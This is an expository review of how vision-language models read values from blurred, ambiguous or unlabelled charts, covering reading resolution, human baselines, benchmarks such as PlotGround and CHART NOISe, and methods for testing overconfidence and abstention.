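# Overconfident readings of noisy and ambiguous charts by vision-language models

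## What a chart lets a reader know about a value

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read numbers from charts, such as one quarter's revenue from a bar chart in a company report or the two-year survival rate from a curve in a medical paper. If a chart has data labels (numbers printed on or beside the bars, points or slices), reading a value is mostly copying. Without labels, the reader has to estimate the value from the drawing. Vision-language models often give an exact number when the image supports only a rough estimate, or no estimate at all.

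A number read from a chart is too exact if it is more precise than the image allows. For a simple chart, a little arithmetic is enough to work out that limit.

### From a bar to a number

Reading an unlabelled value takes three steps. The reader finds the right mark (the bar for March, say), finds its position, and converts that position to a number with the help of the axis. The conversion undoes something the charting software did. As Murrell explains in *Data Verbalisation* (2025), a chart encodes data values as visual features by means of a scale, and for a feature like length the scale ends in a physical size, a number of centimetres or pixels. If two points on the axis sit at heights $p_0$ and $p_1$ and have the values $v_0$ and $v_1$, then a mark at height $p$ has the value

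$$v = v_0 + (p - p_0)\,\frac{v_1 - v_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

This holds for an ordinary linear axis. On a logarithmic axis the same formula works on the logarithms of the values.

Researchers who need numbers from published figures follow these steps literally. For *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data* (2026), two reviewers independently read 28 bar charts from trials of treatments for an eye disease. Using a program called WebPlotDigitizer, they set two reference values on the vertical axis and marked the top of each bar to get its value. Where their values differed, the team took the average. There is some evidence that models also use bar geometry and axis scale. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) copied internal states from one run of a model into another and observed how its preferred answer changed. When they combined the bar geometry from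 one chart with the axis scale from another, both models they studied could favour the value implied by the combination.

If a bar chart's axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels, each pixel represents 0.25 units. A bar whose top is 188 pixels above the baseline therefore has a value of about 47.

A chart's reading resolution is the smallest difference in value that a reader can distinguish from its image. In a sharp copy of this chart, it is roughly one pixel, or 0.25 units. A value of 47.3 would put the top of the bar at 189.2 pixels, which rounds to the same pixel as 47.25. (Grey shading along the edge of a bar can hold a little more information, but it may be lost in a screenshot.) So even a perfect reader of a perfect copy would have little basis for reporting the ".3".

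Suppose blur leaves the top of the bar uncertain by 8 pixels either way. Eight pixels are 2 units, so the true value could be anywhere from 45 to 49. The image supports a reading of "about 47, give or take 2", but not "47.3". The reading resolution has gone from a quarter of a unit to about 4 units, because a reader cannot tell the values in that range apart from the image.

The size of the chart matters as much as the blur. If the same axis covered only 80 pixels, each pixel would represent 1.25 units, and 8 pixels of blur would widen the range to 10 units either way.

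### Noise, ambiguity and absence

Blur, heavy compression and low resolution are forms of noise, which degrades the evidence in an image but doesn't remove it. A good answer in these cases is an estimate with a range. The range widens as the noise gets worse, and whether it is still useful depends on the question. If the top of the example bar were uncertain by 100 pixels, the range would be 22 to 72. That would be little use to a reader who wants the value, but it would still show that the bar passed 20.

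A chart is ambiguous when two readings fit it, even if the image is sharp. Suppose a chart has two bars for March, at 47 and 62, in two blues that are hard to tell apart in the legend, and someone asks for the northern region's value. A range from 47 to 62 would be a poor answer, because it includes values such as 55 that neither reading supports. Picking one bar without comment would be a guess. It is better to give both values and ask which shade stands for the north. Noise can also cause ambiguity, since enough blur or compression will make two distinct blues look the same.

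Absence means that the chart never held the information. Murrell removes all the text from a bar plot of youth offending in New Zealand. A viewer can still see that some bars are longer than others, but cannot tell what amounts they stand for or what the colours mean. Similarly, if the axis had no numbers, the example bar would still reach 47% of the axis height, but its value could be 47 or 470,000. Information is also absent when the question is about April and the chart stops at March. The right response in these cases is an abstention, which means declining to give a value or saying that the image does not allow one. An abstention can still describe what the chart shows. For example, "a little under half the height of the axis, which has no numbers" is true and may be useful.

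An object covering part of the image can hide a value that the original chart showed. If a logo hides everything above 30 on the axis, the visible part of the bar still shows that the value is at least 30. A good answer would give that lower bound and nothing more precise.

When it is unclear whether a chart is noisy or ambiguous, it helps to ask whether a sharper copy of the image would make the value easier to read. It would help if the problem is noise, but not if the axis never had numbers.

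### How well people read charts

The reading resolution is a property of the image, and people do not necessarily reach it. The standard measurements of how accurately people read charts go back to *Graphical Perception* (Cleveland and McGill, 1984). Cleveland and McGill showed people charts with two elements to compare and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They wanted "a quick visual judgment", with no measuring. In one experiment, people compared bars and segments by position along a common scale, or compared segments floating at different heights by length. In the other, they judged bars and pie slices. Each analysis used the answers of 51 people.

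Length judgments had average errors 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as position judgments, and angle judgments on pies had errors about twice as large as position judgments on bars. Cleveland and McGill scored errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted back to percentage points, the typical error in the pie experiment was about 2 points for bars and 4 for slices. In the other experiment, it was between 2.5 and 3.5 points for position and between 5 and 6.5 for length. Of 4,080 judgments of bars and pies, 219 were off by more than about 16 points, and 88% of those were on pies.

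People also tended to answer in multiples of five. Rounding makes their answers somewhat less accurate, but it gives a listener who hears "about 45" a hint of how rough the estimate is.

Participants in the experiments judged ratios and did not read values off an axis. The difference is probably small for the example bar, because on an axis from 0 to 100 a bar's value is the percentage of the axis height it reaches. An error of 2 or 3 units therefore seems a fair guess for a person who glances at a sharp copy without gridlines.

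In *An experiment in graphical perception*, Cleveland and McGill later found much the same order when they had 127 people make 210 judgments each. People judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Professionals with technical training did about as well as high school students. Errors were smallest near the two ends of the percentage range and usually peaked somewhat above the middle, so a bar at 47 is among the harder ones to judge.

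*Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (Heer and Bostock, 2010) repeated the comparison of position and length with paid online workers, about 50 for each chart, and people again judged position more accurately. They almost never mistook which of two elements was smaller (14 wrong answers out of 3,481), so readers can judge the order of two values much more reliably than the gap between them.

Heer and Bostock tested how chart height affects the accuracy of readings. They drew bar and line charts with a scale from 0 to 100 at heights of 40, 80, 160 and 320 pixels, and asked people for the difference between two values. Errors were clearly larger at 40 pixels, but did not differ significantly among the taller charts. Accuracy levelled off at about the height where one pixel corresponds to one unit of data, and beyond that height the reader's eye seems to limit accuracy. Gridlines helped, though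 the results suggest keeping them at least 8 pixels apart.

People read charts much more accurately when they measure than when they glance. *Crack width and crack spacing in reinforced and prestressed concrete elements* (2024) compares values digitised from 24 graphs with the tables that the original experimenters had published alongside them. On average the digitised values were within 1% of the tables, with a scatter of 2.6% for crack widths and 0.7% for steel stresses. For a bar at 47, that scatter would be 1.2 or 0.3 units.

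A reader who takes care with the vertical axis can still make mistakes elsewhere. In *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted* (2023), four people each digitised 43 time series. Their vertical values were very accurate, but between 9% and 35% of the series, depending on the person, had important errors in the time points, so an accurate value could be assigned to the wrong month. A likely common cause was that tick marks and data points did not line up in the original graph.

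Such figures do not carry over very far to a new chart if Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) are right. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* argues that the type of chart does not predict well how accurately people will read it, because the data and small design choices change the image that reaches the eye. In one example, the arrangement of the icons in a display accounts for most of the variation in how well people estimate a rate from it. Much of the evidence concerns patterns, such as spotting the odd map in a line-up. The argument may apply less to reading one bar against an axis, which is very close to the simple decoding that the paper criticises. Still, it is a good reason to work out the reading resolution from the pixels of the chart in hand instead of assuming that people can read bars to within 2 points and pies to within 4. A human baseline for a test should come from people answering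 the same questions. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) does this on a large scale, comparing eight models with people on questions from six existing tests.

### Wrong, invented or too sure

A misreading is a wrong value for something visible in the chart. On the sharp copy of the example, 57 is a misreading; perhaps the reader counted from the wrong gridline. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) divides models' perceptual errors into misinterpreted colours, misread values and attention to the wrong bar or point. Here, any of these is a misreading if it produces a wrong value. A numerical answer is wrong if its error exceeds the tolerance. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of document-reading software, allows small differences when a value must be estimated from an axis.

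A fabricated value is one given for something the image does not show or no longer lets a reader recover. If the axis has no numbers, a reading of "47" is fabricated, even if 47 is the value in the spreadsheet behind the chart.

A model's confidence is an estimate of the probability that its answer is right, which either the model states or a tester computes from its outputs. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Overconfidence means that confidence is higher than accuracy. Both are properties of many answers, so testers measure them over groups of answers with similar confidence.

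A model can be wrong about the blurred bar without being overconfident. If the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 45 to 49, and an answer within 1 unit counts as correct, then "47" is right when the true value is between 46 and 48, which is half the time. The right confidence for that answer is therefore 50%, even if the value in the spreadsheet turns out to be 48.6 and the answer is wrong.

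Another model answers "47.3" with 99% confidence, and the value in the spreadsheet happens to be 47.3. The answer is right, but the confidence is far too high. Over a hundred bars with the same blur, about fifty such answers would be right under that tolerance, and two or three would be right if the decimal also had to match.

Most people who ask about a chart never ask for a probability, so they may well judge how sure the model is by the decimals it gives. A reading of "47.3" is therefore a problem even when the model states no confidence. It falls within the range that the blurred image supports, so it is hardly a misreading, but the image is not clear enough to justify the last digit.

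Reporting low confidence does not justify inventing a number. A model that answers "47, with 5% confidence" for a bar on an unnumbered axis may be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have read that value from the chart.

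## How models arrive at exact numbers

A model's errors are several times larger when it has to estimate values than when it can copy data labels. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in two pilot experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

The team first had the model turn 200 charts into tables, then checked the rows, columns and headings by hand. The model got the structure right on 194 charts, or 97%. Of the other six tables, four had extra rows or columns, and in two the model had misinterpreted a row or column.

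The test of values used the specifications of 50 charts (bars, stacked bars, single lines, grouped lines and pies), each drawn twice, with and without data labels. Values were requested one at a time and, in a separate run, as a whole table. The score was the average error as a percentage of the true value, with each error capped at 100%. With labels, the average error was 1.8% for single questions and 1.3% for whole tables. Without labels, it was 7.4% and 7.2%. Both versions of a chart held the same data, so the missing labels account for the gap.

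A correctly copied label has no error, so the small average error on labelled charts probably comes from a few larger mistakes, such as a label copied from the wrong bar. When a model estimates values instead, every value can be somewhat wrong, and those errors are harder to spot in a finished table.

### Unlabelled charts on a larger scale

He and colleagues then built ExChart-Bench, a test with 3,600 unlabelled charts and 33,757 values. They took 744 of the charts from real publications and websites and painted out any labels by hand. With each chart, the model received a table with the headings filled in and the values masked, so it only had to supply the values.

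The score here is the average error as a percentage of the largest value in the chart. If a chart peaks at 100, a score of 6% means an average miss of 6 units. A table that the scoring program could not read counted as 100% error throughout. These are the scores of six of the eleven general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier (lower is better):

| Model | All charts | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
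|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 9.1% | 8.8% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.0% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

GLM-4.5V had the lowest error overall. On bar charts, it and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by a little under 4% of the largest value, not much worse than a person glancing at the chart, who would probably be off by 2 or 3 units. Radar charts, which plot values as distances from a centre, were much harder for most models.

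Some of the errors followed a pattern. When a line had a sudden spike, models tended to repeat a neighbouring value or continue a smooth trend. A bar of zero height often led models to give wrong values for that bar and the ones after it. On axes with very large numbers, models often got the number of digits wrong. Values later in the output were also less accurate. He and colleagues suspect that models partly base later numbers on the ones they have already written.

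A model that smooths out a visible spike has misread the chart. But the smoothed values look plausible, so someone who checks the table without the chart has no reason to question them.

### Sixteen models on real scientific figures

*PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested more recent models, using figures from biology preprints whose authors had posted the underlying spreadsheets. An AI agent matched figures to spreadsheets, worked out how to get each plotted value from the data, and wrote questions such as how tall a certain bar in panel B is. It rejected panels with the values printed on them. Four people then checked all 1,205 candidate questions with WebPlotDigitizer, and a fifth settled the 131 doubtful cases. This left 1,119 questions from 1,066 preprints.

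Each of the sixteen models received the complete figure, often with several panels, at no more than 1,600 pixels on its longer side. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, or within 2% by a stricter standard.

| Model | Correct within ±5% | Correct within ±2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.1% | 66.6% |
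| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.8% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Inkling | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.3% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |
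| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 28.6% | 17.0% |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was off by 2% to 5% on about one question in seven, and Kimi K3 was off by that much on nearly one in four. Every model did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots (a type of scatter plot common in genetics), perhaps because the model first had to find one labelled point among many.

The size of the panel determines whether a miss at ±2% is the model's fault. For a bar at 47 on an axis from 0 to 100, 2% is 0.94 units. If the axis is 400 pixels tall, that is almost 4 pixels, and a careful reader should be able to read the bar that precisely. If the axis is only 100 pixels tall, one pixel is a whole unit, so an error of one pixel is enough to fail. The questions favour large, uncrowded marks, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

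All sixteen models gave a number for every question in PlotGround, nearly 18,000 answers in total. Even the weakest model, which was wrong on 71% of the questions at the wider tolerance, never abstained. The prompt allowed null as an answer but did not explain when it would be appropriate. The reviewers had also removed the questions whose target nobody could read reliably, so a number was always the right kind of answer. PlotGround therefore cannot show whether the models would abstain when they should.

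### Ticks and favourite numbers

One bar in PlotGround has a value of 4.99 on an axis labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and extends past the last gridline. Eight of the sixteen models answered 4. Three answered 5, which is within the tolerance, and two gave 4.2 and 4.5. The others were further off, with answers as high as 40. Zhang and colleagues describe this as snapping to tick marks, meaning that the model reports the nearest labelled tick, or a round number close to it, instead of a position between or beyond the ticks.

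People also round, and *Anchoring and Alignment* (2025), a study of how people judge parts of a whole, describes earlier findings that estimates shift towards scale marks. But a person would round 4.99 to 5. A model's answer of 4 is about 20% too low, and the reader can't distinguish it from a 4 that the model read correctly.

If models round bar heights to tick values, a test will overstate their accuracy when many of its bars end exactly on a tick. Zhang and colleagues noticed this rounding while inspecting individual errors and did not measure how common it is. It would be easy to measure by drawing the same bar at a tick and at several heights between two ticks.

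Models also favour certain numbers on other instruments. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, tested models on gauges, rulers, clocks and other measuring devices. Answers from two model families clustered at multiples of ten, even when the models reasoned at length first. On clocks, models favoured 10:10. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave that answer for 73% of real clock photographs, although the team had deliberately avoided photographs showing that time. Advertisements usually show clocks set to 10:10, so the training data is a likely cause.

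Some experimental evidence supports that explanation. Lin and colleagues trained a smaller model from the same family on synthetic instruments, with the clock times spread evenly, and its share of 10:10 answers on real clocks fell from 24% to 3%. But the training also made the model better at reading instruments in general, which could account for part of the drop.

In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), models estimated the slant of textured surfaces in degrees, and their answers clustered on a few values. Some models repeated the example number in the prompt, so a tester should keep example values out of chart questions. The paper suggests that models often give round numbers because these are common in ordinary text, which is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Further training on the task weakened the clustering but did not eliminate it.

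### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal ratios. If a factor of ten covers $d$ pixels, a reading that is $k$ pixels too high is too large by a factor of

$$10^{k/d}$$

On a logarithmic axis with 100 pixels per factor of ten, reading a point one pixel too high makes the value 2.3% too large, and reading it eight pixels too high makes the value 20% too large. A small error in position can therefore put a reading outside even a generous tolerance.

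In an example from PlotGround, a model answered 300 for a point at 252.59 on a logarithmic axis, an error of about 19%. If the labels on either side were 100 and 1,000, the true position would be 40% of the way up the interval and the answer 48%, about 7 or 8 pixels apart at this size. A reader who mistook the axis for a linear one would have answered about 460. The answer of 300 fits Zhang and colleagues' more general observation that models recognise a logarithmic axis but convert the position poorly. It may also be another case of models defaulting to certain round numbers.

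### Inside the model

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, an adapter converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a few digits) at a time. This design doesn't limit the number of digits in the answer to what can be read from the chart, so the model can write "47.3" even when the chart can only be read to the nearest whole number.

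Even so, models do use the geometry of a bar. Niu and colleagues found evidence of this with activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of charts that differ in one respect, such as a bar that reaches 20 in one chart and 25 in the other. They run the model on the chart with 25, but replace its internal states at certain image positions with those from the run with 20. If the model now prefers 20, the copied states carried information about the bar's height.

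To measure the effect, they take the log-probability that the model assigns to "20" minus the one it assigns to "25". Call this difference $M_{20}$ for the chart with 20, $M_{25}$ for the chart with 25, and $M_p$ for the patched run. The restoration score is

$$R = \frac{M_p - M_{25}}{M_{20} - M_{25}}$$

A score of 1 means the copied states fully restored the preference for 20, and a score of 0 means they had no effect.

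States from around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, gave an average score of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. States from the part of the bar that both charts share gave 0.33 and 0.49, although that part covered about twice as many image positions. So these models get a bar's value mostly from where it ends, as they should. The shared part still has some effect, probably because the encoder spreads information to neighbouring positions.

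Niu and colleagues also tested how the models combine a bar's height with the axis. For example, one chart has a bar at 20, a second has the bar one tick higher at 25, and two more repeat these with every number on the axis doubled, so that the bars read 40 and 50. The researchers ran a model on the chart with 20, but replaced the bar's states with those from the chart with 25 and the axis states with those from the chart with 40. None of these three charts has 50 as its answer, yet InternVL rated 50 the most likely of the four values in 99.6% of such cases, and Qwen did in 90.8%. When both sets of states came from the chart with 50, the figure was 99.6% for both models.

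Even on these clean charts, the models read the axis less reliably than the other parts. When only the bar height, the legend or the category labels changed, Qwen read both charts in a pair correctly about 95% of the time. When the axis scale changed, that rate fell to 72%. InternVL's rate fell from about 95% to 85%.

The patching experiments used two small models and synthetic charts with whole-number values, and included only charts that both models had read correctly. The experiments can therefore help explain how these models read a chart correctly, but they cannot by themselves explain fabrication, because they included no fabricated values. Explaining fabrication would require finding out what a model uses internally in place of the axis scale when the axis has no numbers.

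### Where position gets lost

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied the errors and successes of three vision-language models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. Their test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions about simple scatter plots with up to 16 points, all at whole-number positions on axes from 0 to 8. The models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, answered 55% to 69% of the questions correctly. LLaMA-3.2 listed the coordinates of the points with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots but only 20% on the most crowded.

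To find out where the models lost the coordinates, Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a point's position from a model's internal states. Probes on the vision encoder were 100% accurate for all three models. In the language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover, rose from layer to layer for LLaMA-3.2 but never reached the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high for InternVL3, which was also the best at the task.

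The researchers then gave the models the correct coordinates as text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, so their arithmetic was not the main problem. InternVL3 gained little because it already listed coordinates accurately. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is passing information from the vision part of the model to the language part. Training on 100,000 further examples raised accuracy to between 78% and 86%, and they take the remaining errors as a sign that more training alone would not be enough.

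This is good evidence that a model can fail to report information its vision encoder has captured, but weaker evidence about precision. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. These probes also only had to distinguish whole-number positions, so they could succeed even if the encoder lost the difference between 47 and 49.

If the language model receives only a vague signal about position, it still has to write something, and the number it writes will look the same as one based on a clear signal. The factors that determine that number are less well understood.

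### Expected text

Models may get exact numbers from language priors, which are learned expectations about what text is likely to come next. Several teams have tested these priors directly, but mostly on printed words.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 documents and asked models to transcribe them without adding anything. In one of the two document collections, when Qwen3-VL-235B got a scrambled word wrong, it wrote the original word 69% of the time, while Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program, never did. When the team swapped in look-alike letters, Qwen wrote the original word in 80% of its errors. Some of that may be ordinary confusion between letters, since Tesseract also did this in 15% of its errors. When the team replaced words with random letters, Qwen wrote the original less than 1% of the time.

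*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) has similar examples from another model, DeepSeek-OCR, which turned "ayreadl" into "already" and a scrambled "repeated" into "expected". Priors also seem to matter more as the image gets worse. In *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), a document-reading model did better on normal text than on text with shuffled characters, and the gap widened at low resolution.

But errors that look alike do not always have the same cause. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. Altered characters caused many more errors in these models than in two traditional programs. For three of the models, the team also compared the probability of each Greek token with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, wrong but real words depended less on the image than simple letter confusions did,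 which suggests that the model guessed those words from context. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the wrong but real words depended more on the image than the letter confusions did.

It is unclear how far this applies to charts. Most of a word is often enough to predict the rest, but knowing that a bar's value starts with a 4 barely helps predict the next digit. In this respect, an unlabelled value is more like a string of random letters, which models did not restore. Priors should matter most when the subject makes the value guessable, as with the population of a well-known country, or when neighbouring points suggest a smooth trend. The smoothed spikes in ExChart-Bench fit this idea, which He and colleagues suggest but did not test.

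Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took 440 questions from three published chart benchmarks, rebuilt the charts as code, and drew ten new versions of each with different data. Then they looked at the questions a model had answered correctly on the original chart. A model relying on memory should tend to give the old answer for the new data.

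On ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three for this purpose, nine proprietary models gave the correct new answer 58% of the time on average, a new wrong answer 33% of the time and the old answer 9% of the time. For six open models, the figures were 41%, 43% and 16%. On ChartQA, which has more conventional charts, the proprietary models gave the old answer less than 1% of the time and the open models about 2% of the time.

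Remembered answers can therefore explain only a minority of these errors. They may not explain all the repeated answers, because a model can also repeat an answer when it fails to detect a change in the chart. Three of the models reused many more claims about the original chart in their explanations when they repeated an old answer than when they gave a new wrong one. That is consistent with memory, but Jiang and colleagues say their analysis cannot distinguish memory from chance, difficulty or misreading. The charts were also clean, and priors may have more influence on how models read blurred ones.

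Models rely more on text in the prompt when a chart is blurred. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer. As they added blur and noise to the charts, six open models shifted towards the report's answer. Garbling the reports instead shifted the models towards the chart's answer, but by less. Pictures of plain tables gave the same result, so the effect is not specific to graphs. When a model can hardly read a chart, it could therefore take the number from a caption or a nearby paragraph.

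This concerns text in the model's input, not expectations from training. To test whether models rely more on learned expectations as a chart becomes less readable, researchers could blur Jiang and colleagues' altered charts and count how often the old answers return.

### Rewards for answering

Another common explanation is that training rewards models for giving an answer. Suppose a correct value scores 1 point and any other response, including an abstention, scores 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Training that raises this score will favour guessing over abstaining, even when the chart is unreadable.

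Some published methods do have incentives of this kind. Lin and colleagues trained a model to read instruments by rewarding correct readings and the right output format. ExChart-Bench counts an empty cell as a 100% error, so even a wild guess cannot score worse than a blank. Both choices are reasonable when every image contains a readable value. They would cause problems if models carried the habit of always giving a value over to images without a readable one, which neither study tested. This explanation for fabricated chart values is plausible but remains a conjecture.

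A model could learn to give unjustified decimals if its training answers contain digits that nobody can read from the chart. Chart-reading datasets often take their answers from the table behind the chart, which can hold far more digits than the image shows. One reference answer in PlotGround, a test set rather than a training set, is 46.86007339557034. A developer could check for this effect by training one copy of a model on full-precision answers and another on answers rounded to the precision readable from the chart, then comparing the decimals they give for the same blurred bars.

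## Testing with blurred, noisy and partly covered charts

In a corruption test, a model answers the same question about a clean chart and about degraded copies of it. The clean chart shows whether the model can answer the question at all, and the drop in accuracy on the copies measures the effect of the degradation. A test of overconfidence must also count how often the model declines to answer or warns that it can't read the image properly, which most corruption tests don't do.

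### Choosing corruptions and severities

The corruptions should be ones that occur when people scan, photograph, shrink or repeatedly save charts. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) started from 19 corruptions that earlier researchers had compiled for testing image recognition. They judged 15 at least moderately relevant to charts and dropped fog, frost, snow and glass blur. They tested ten: three kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, JPEG compression, pixelation, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation.

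Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, chose their corruptions by experiment. They tried 18 on six models, using 100 questions about text-rich images, and looked for ones that lowered accuracy, did more harm as severity rose, and affected some models more than others. They settled on glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow. Two of these are on Shin and colleagues' list of implausible corruptions, but Cheng and colleagues had a different aim, which was to tell models apart rather than imitate real damage. A tester checking whether a model can handle scanned reports should choose realistic corruptions.

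Pixelation reduced accuracy the most in that pilot, by 46% on average. Cheng and colleagues left it out because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate severity. That makes sense for ranking models by accuracy, but an unreadable chart is useful for testing overconfidence if the tester changes the expected response to an abstention.

A severity setting is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chart. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) applies six kinds of phone-camera damage to food photographs, each at three severities. One kind shrinks the image to 50%, 30% or 15% of its size and then enlarges it again. If a chart's axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels, shrinking leaves 200, 120 or 60 pixels, so each pixel covers 0.5, 0.8 or 1.7 units. If the axis is only 80 pixels long, the strongest setting leaves 12 pixels, each covering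 more than 8 units. At least for this kind of damage, testers can therefore choose settings by how many units each remaining pixel covers.

Making different corruptions equally severe is harder. In their pilot, Cheng and colleagues adjusted each one until a program that estimates how different two images look rated it equally far from the clean image. But a chart that has lost its tick labels can look as damaged as one that has only changed colour. A stronger setting doesn't always do more harm, either. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which covers general questions about images, glass blur lowered the score of the model Gemma 3 12B by 8.9 at low severity but only 4.6 at middle severity. A small pilot run will reveal such reversals before the main test.

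Real images often have several faults at once. When Cheng and colleagues combined pixelation with snow on documents, GPT-5.1 lost 12.7 percentage points, nearly twice the sum of the two separate losses. Most other pairs caused a loss about equal to the sum of their separate losses, or somewhat smaller. Combined corruptions may be closer to a bad photograph, but they make it hard to tell which fault caused the loss, so each corruption is worth testing alone too.

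### Questions, readers and records

The question and its answer should stay the same for every copy of the chart. Every model should also get exactly the same copies, which Ghosh and colleagues ensured by fixing the random seed for each image. Their strongest setting combined a blur of radius 3, noise with a standard deviation of 25 and contrast reduced to 70%.

Removing data labels before corrupting the chart also helps. On a labelled chart, blur mainly tests whether the model can still read the printed digits, and a light blur often reduces recent models' accuracy far less than removing the labels does.

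Even when the correct answer is fixed, the tolerance can be too strict. After blur, the true value of the bar described earlier could be anywhere from 45 to 49, so a perfect reader would answer 47. That answer is always within a 5% tolerance but is within a 1% tolerance only about a quarter of the time, so a test using 1% would show a large loss of accuracy that no model could have avoided.

People should then answer the same questions about the degraded charts. Testers need this check to tell whether a model misread a readable chart or gave a value for an unreadable one. If nearly everyone answers correctly, a wrong value from the model is a misreading. If hardly anyone does, the original answer is no longer a fair basis for grading, and the model should perhaps have abstained.

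Graders should mark each response separately for its answer (right, wrong or none) and for whether it included a warning. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while another gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first gives four times as many wrong answers.

### CHART NOISe

Shin and colleagues built CHART NOISe, a set of exam-style questions about damaged charts, and counted warnings as part of the work. They drew 200 charts at random from ChartQAPro, an existing benchmark, and kept 100 that were complex enough. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote one question per chart, and the researchers revised the wrong or too easy ones. The format comes from the English section of Korea's university entrance exam. The model is given five statements about a chart and must identify the false one.

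The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which is still a current model. On real Korean school exam questions, each model got at least 97 of 100 right for the two lower grades and at least 95 of 108 for the highest. The new questions were harder, even with clean charts.

Each of the ten corruptions was applied at minor and major severity, levels 2 and 4 on an established five-level scale. These are the correct answers out of 100, with minor severity first. Numbers in brackets show how often the model asked for clarification or flagged a problem with the image.

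| Corruption | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean chart) | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Brightness | 64 / 63 | 71 / 70 | 84 / 81 |
| Contrast | 66 / 63 | 71 / 57 (1) | 72 / 57 (1) |
| Saturation | 66 / 60 | 75 / 70 | 86 / 86 |
| Defocus blur | 53 (6) / 54 (20) | 62 / 51 (9) | 72 / 50 (11) |
| Gaussian blur | 61 (7) / 45 (16) | 66 / 54 (11) | 65 / 54 (11) |
| Motion blur | 59 / 49 (6) | 68 (2) / 45 (25) | 84 / 77 |
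| Gaussian noise | 60 / 59 | 74 / 68 | 75 / 67 |
| Impulse noise | 61 / 59 | 70 / 67 (2) | 70 / 67 (2) |
| JPEG compression | 61 / 61 | 74 / 75 | 85 / 85 |
| Pixelation | 57 / 55 | 72 / 72 | 86 / 79 |

Major damage lowered GPT-4o's average score across the ten corruptions from 70 to 57, Claude's from 76 to 63 and Gemini's from 88 to 70. Blur was the most harmful for all three, although motion blur hurt Gemini much less than the others. JPEG compression barely affected Claude or Gemini.

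In the table, Claude and Gemini have the same accuracy and the same number of flags at major severity for contrast, Gaussian blur and impulse noise. One such match could easily be chance, but three suggest a copying error, and it isn't clear which model's figures would be right. GPT-4o's results do not have this problem.

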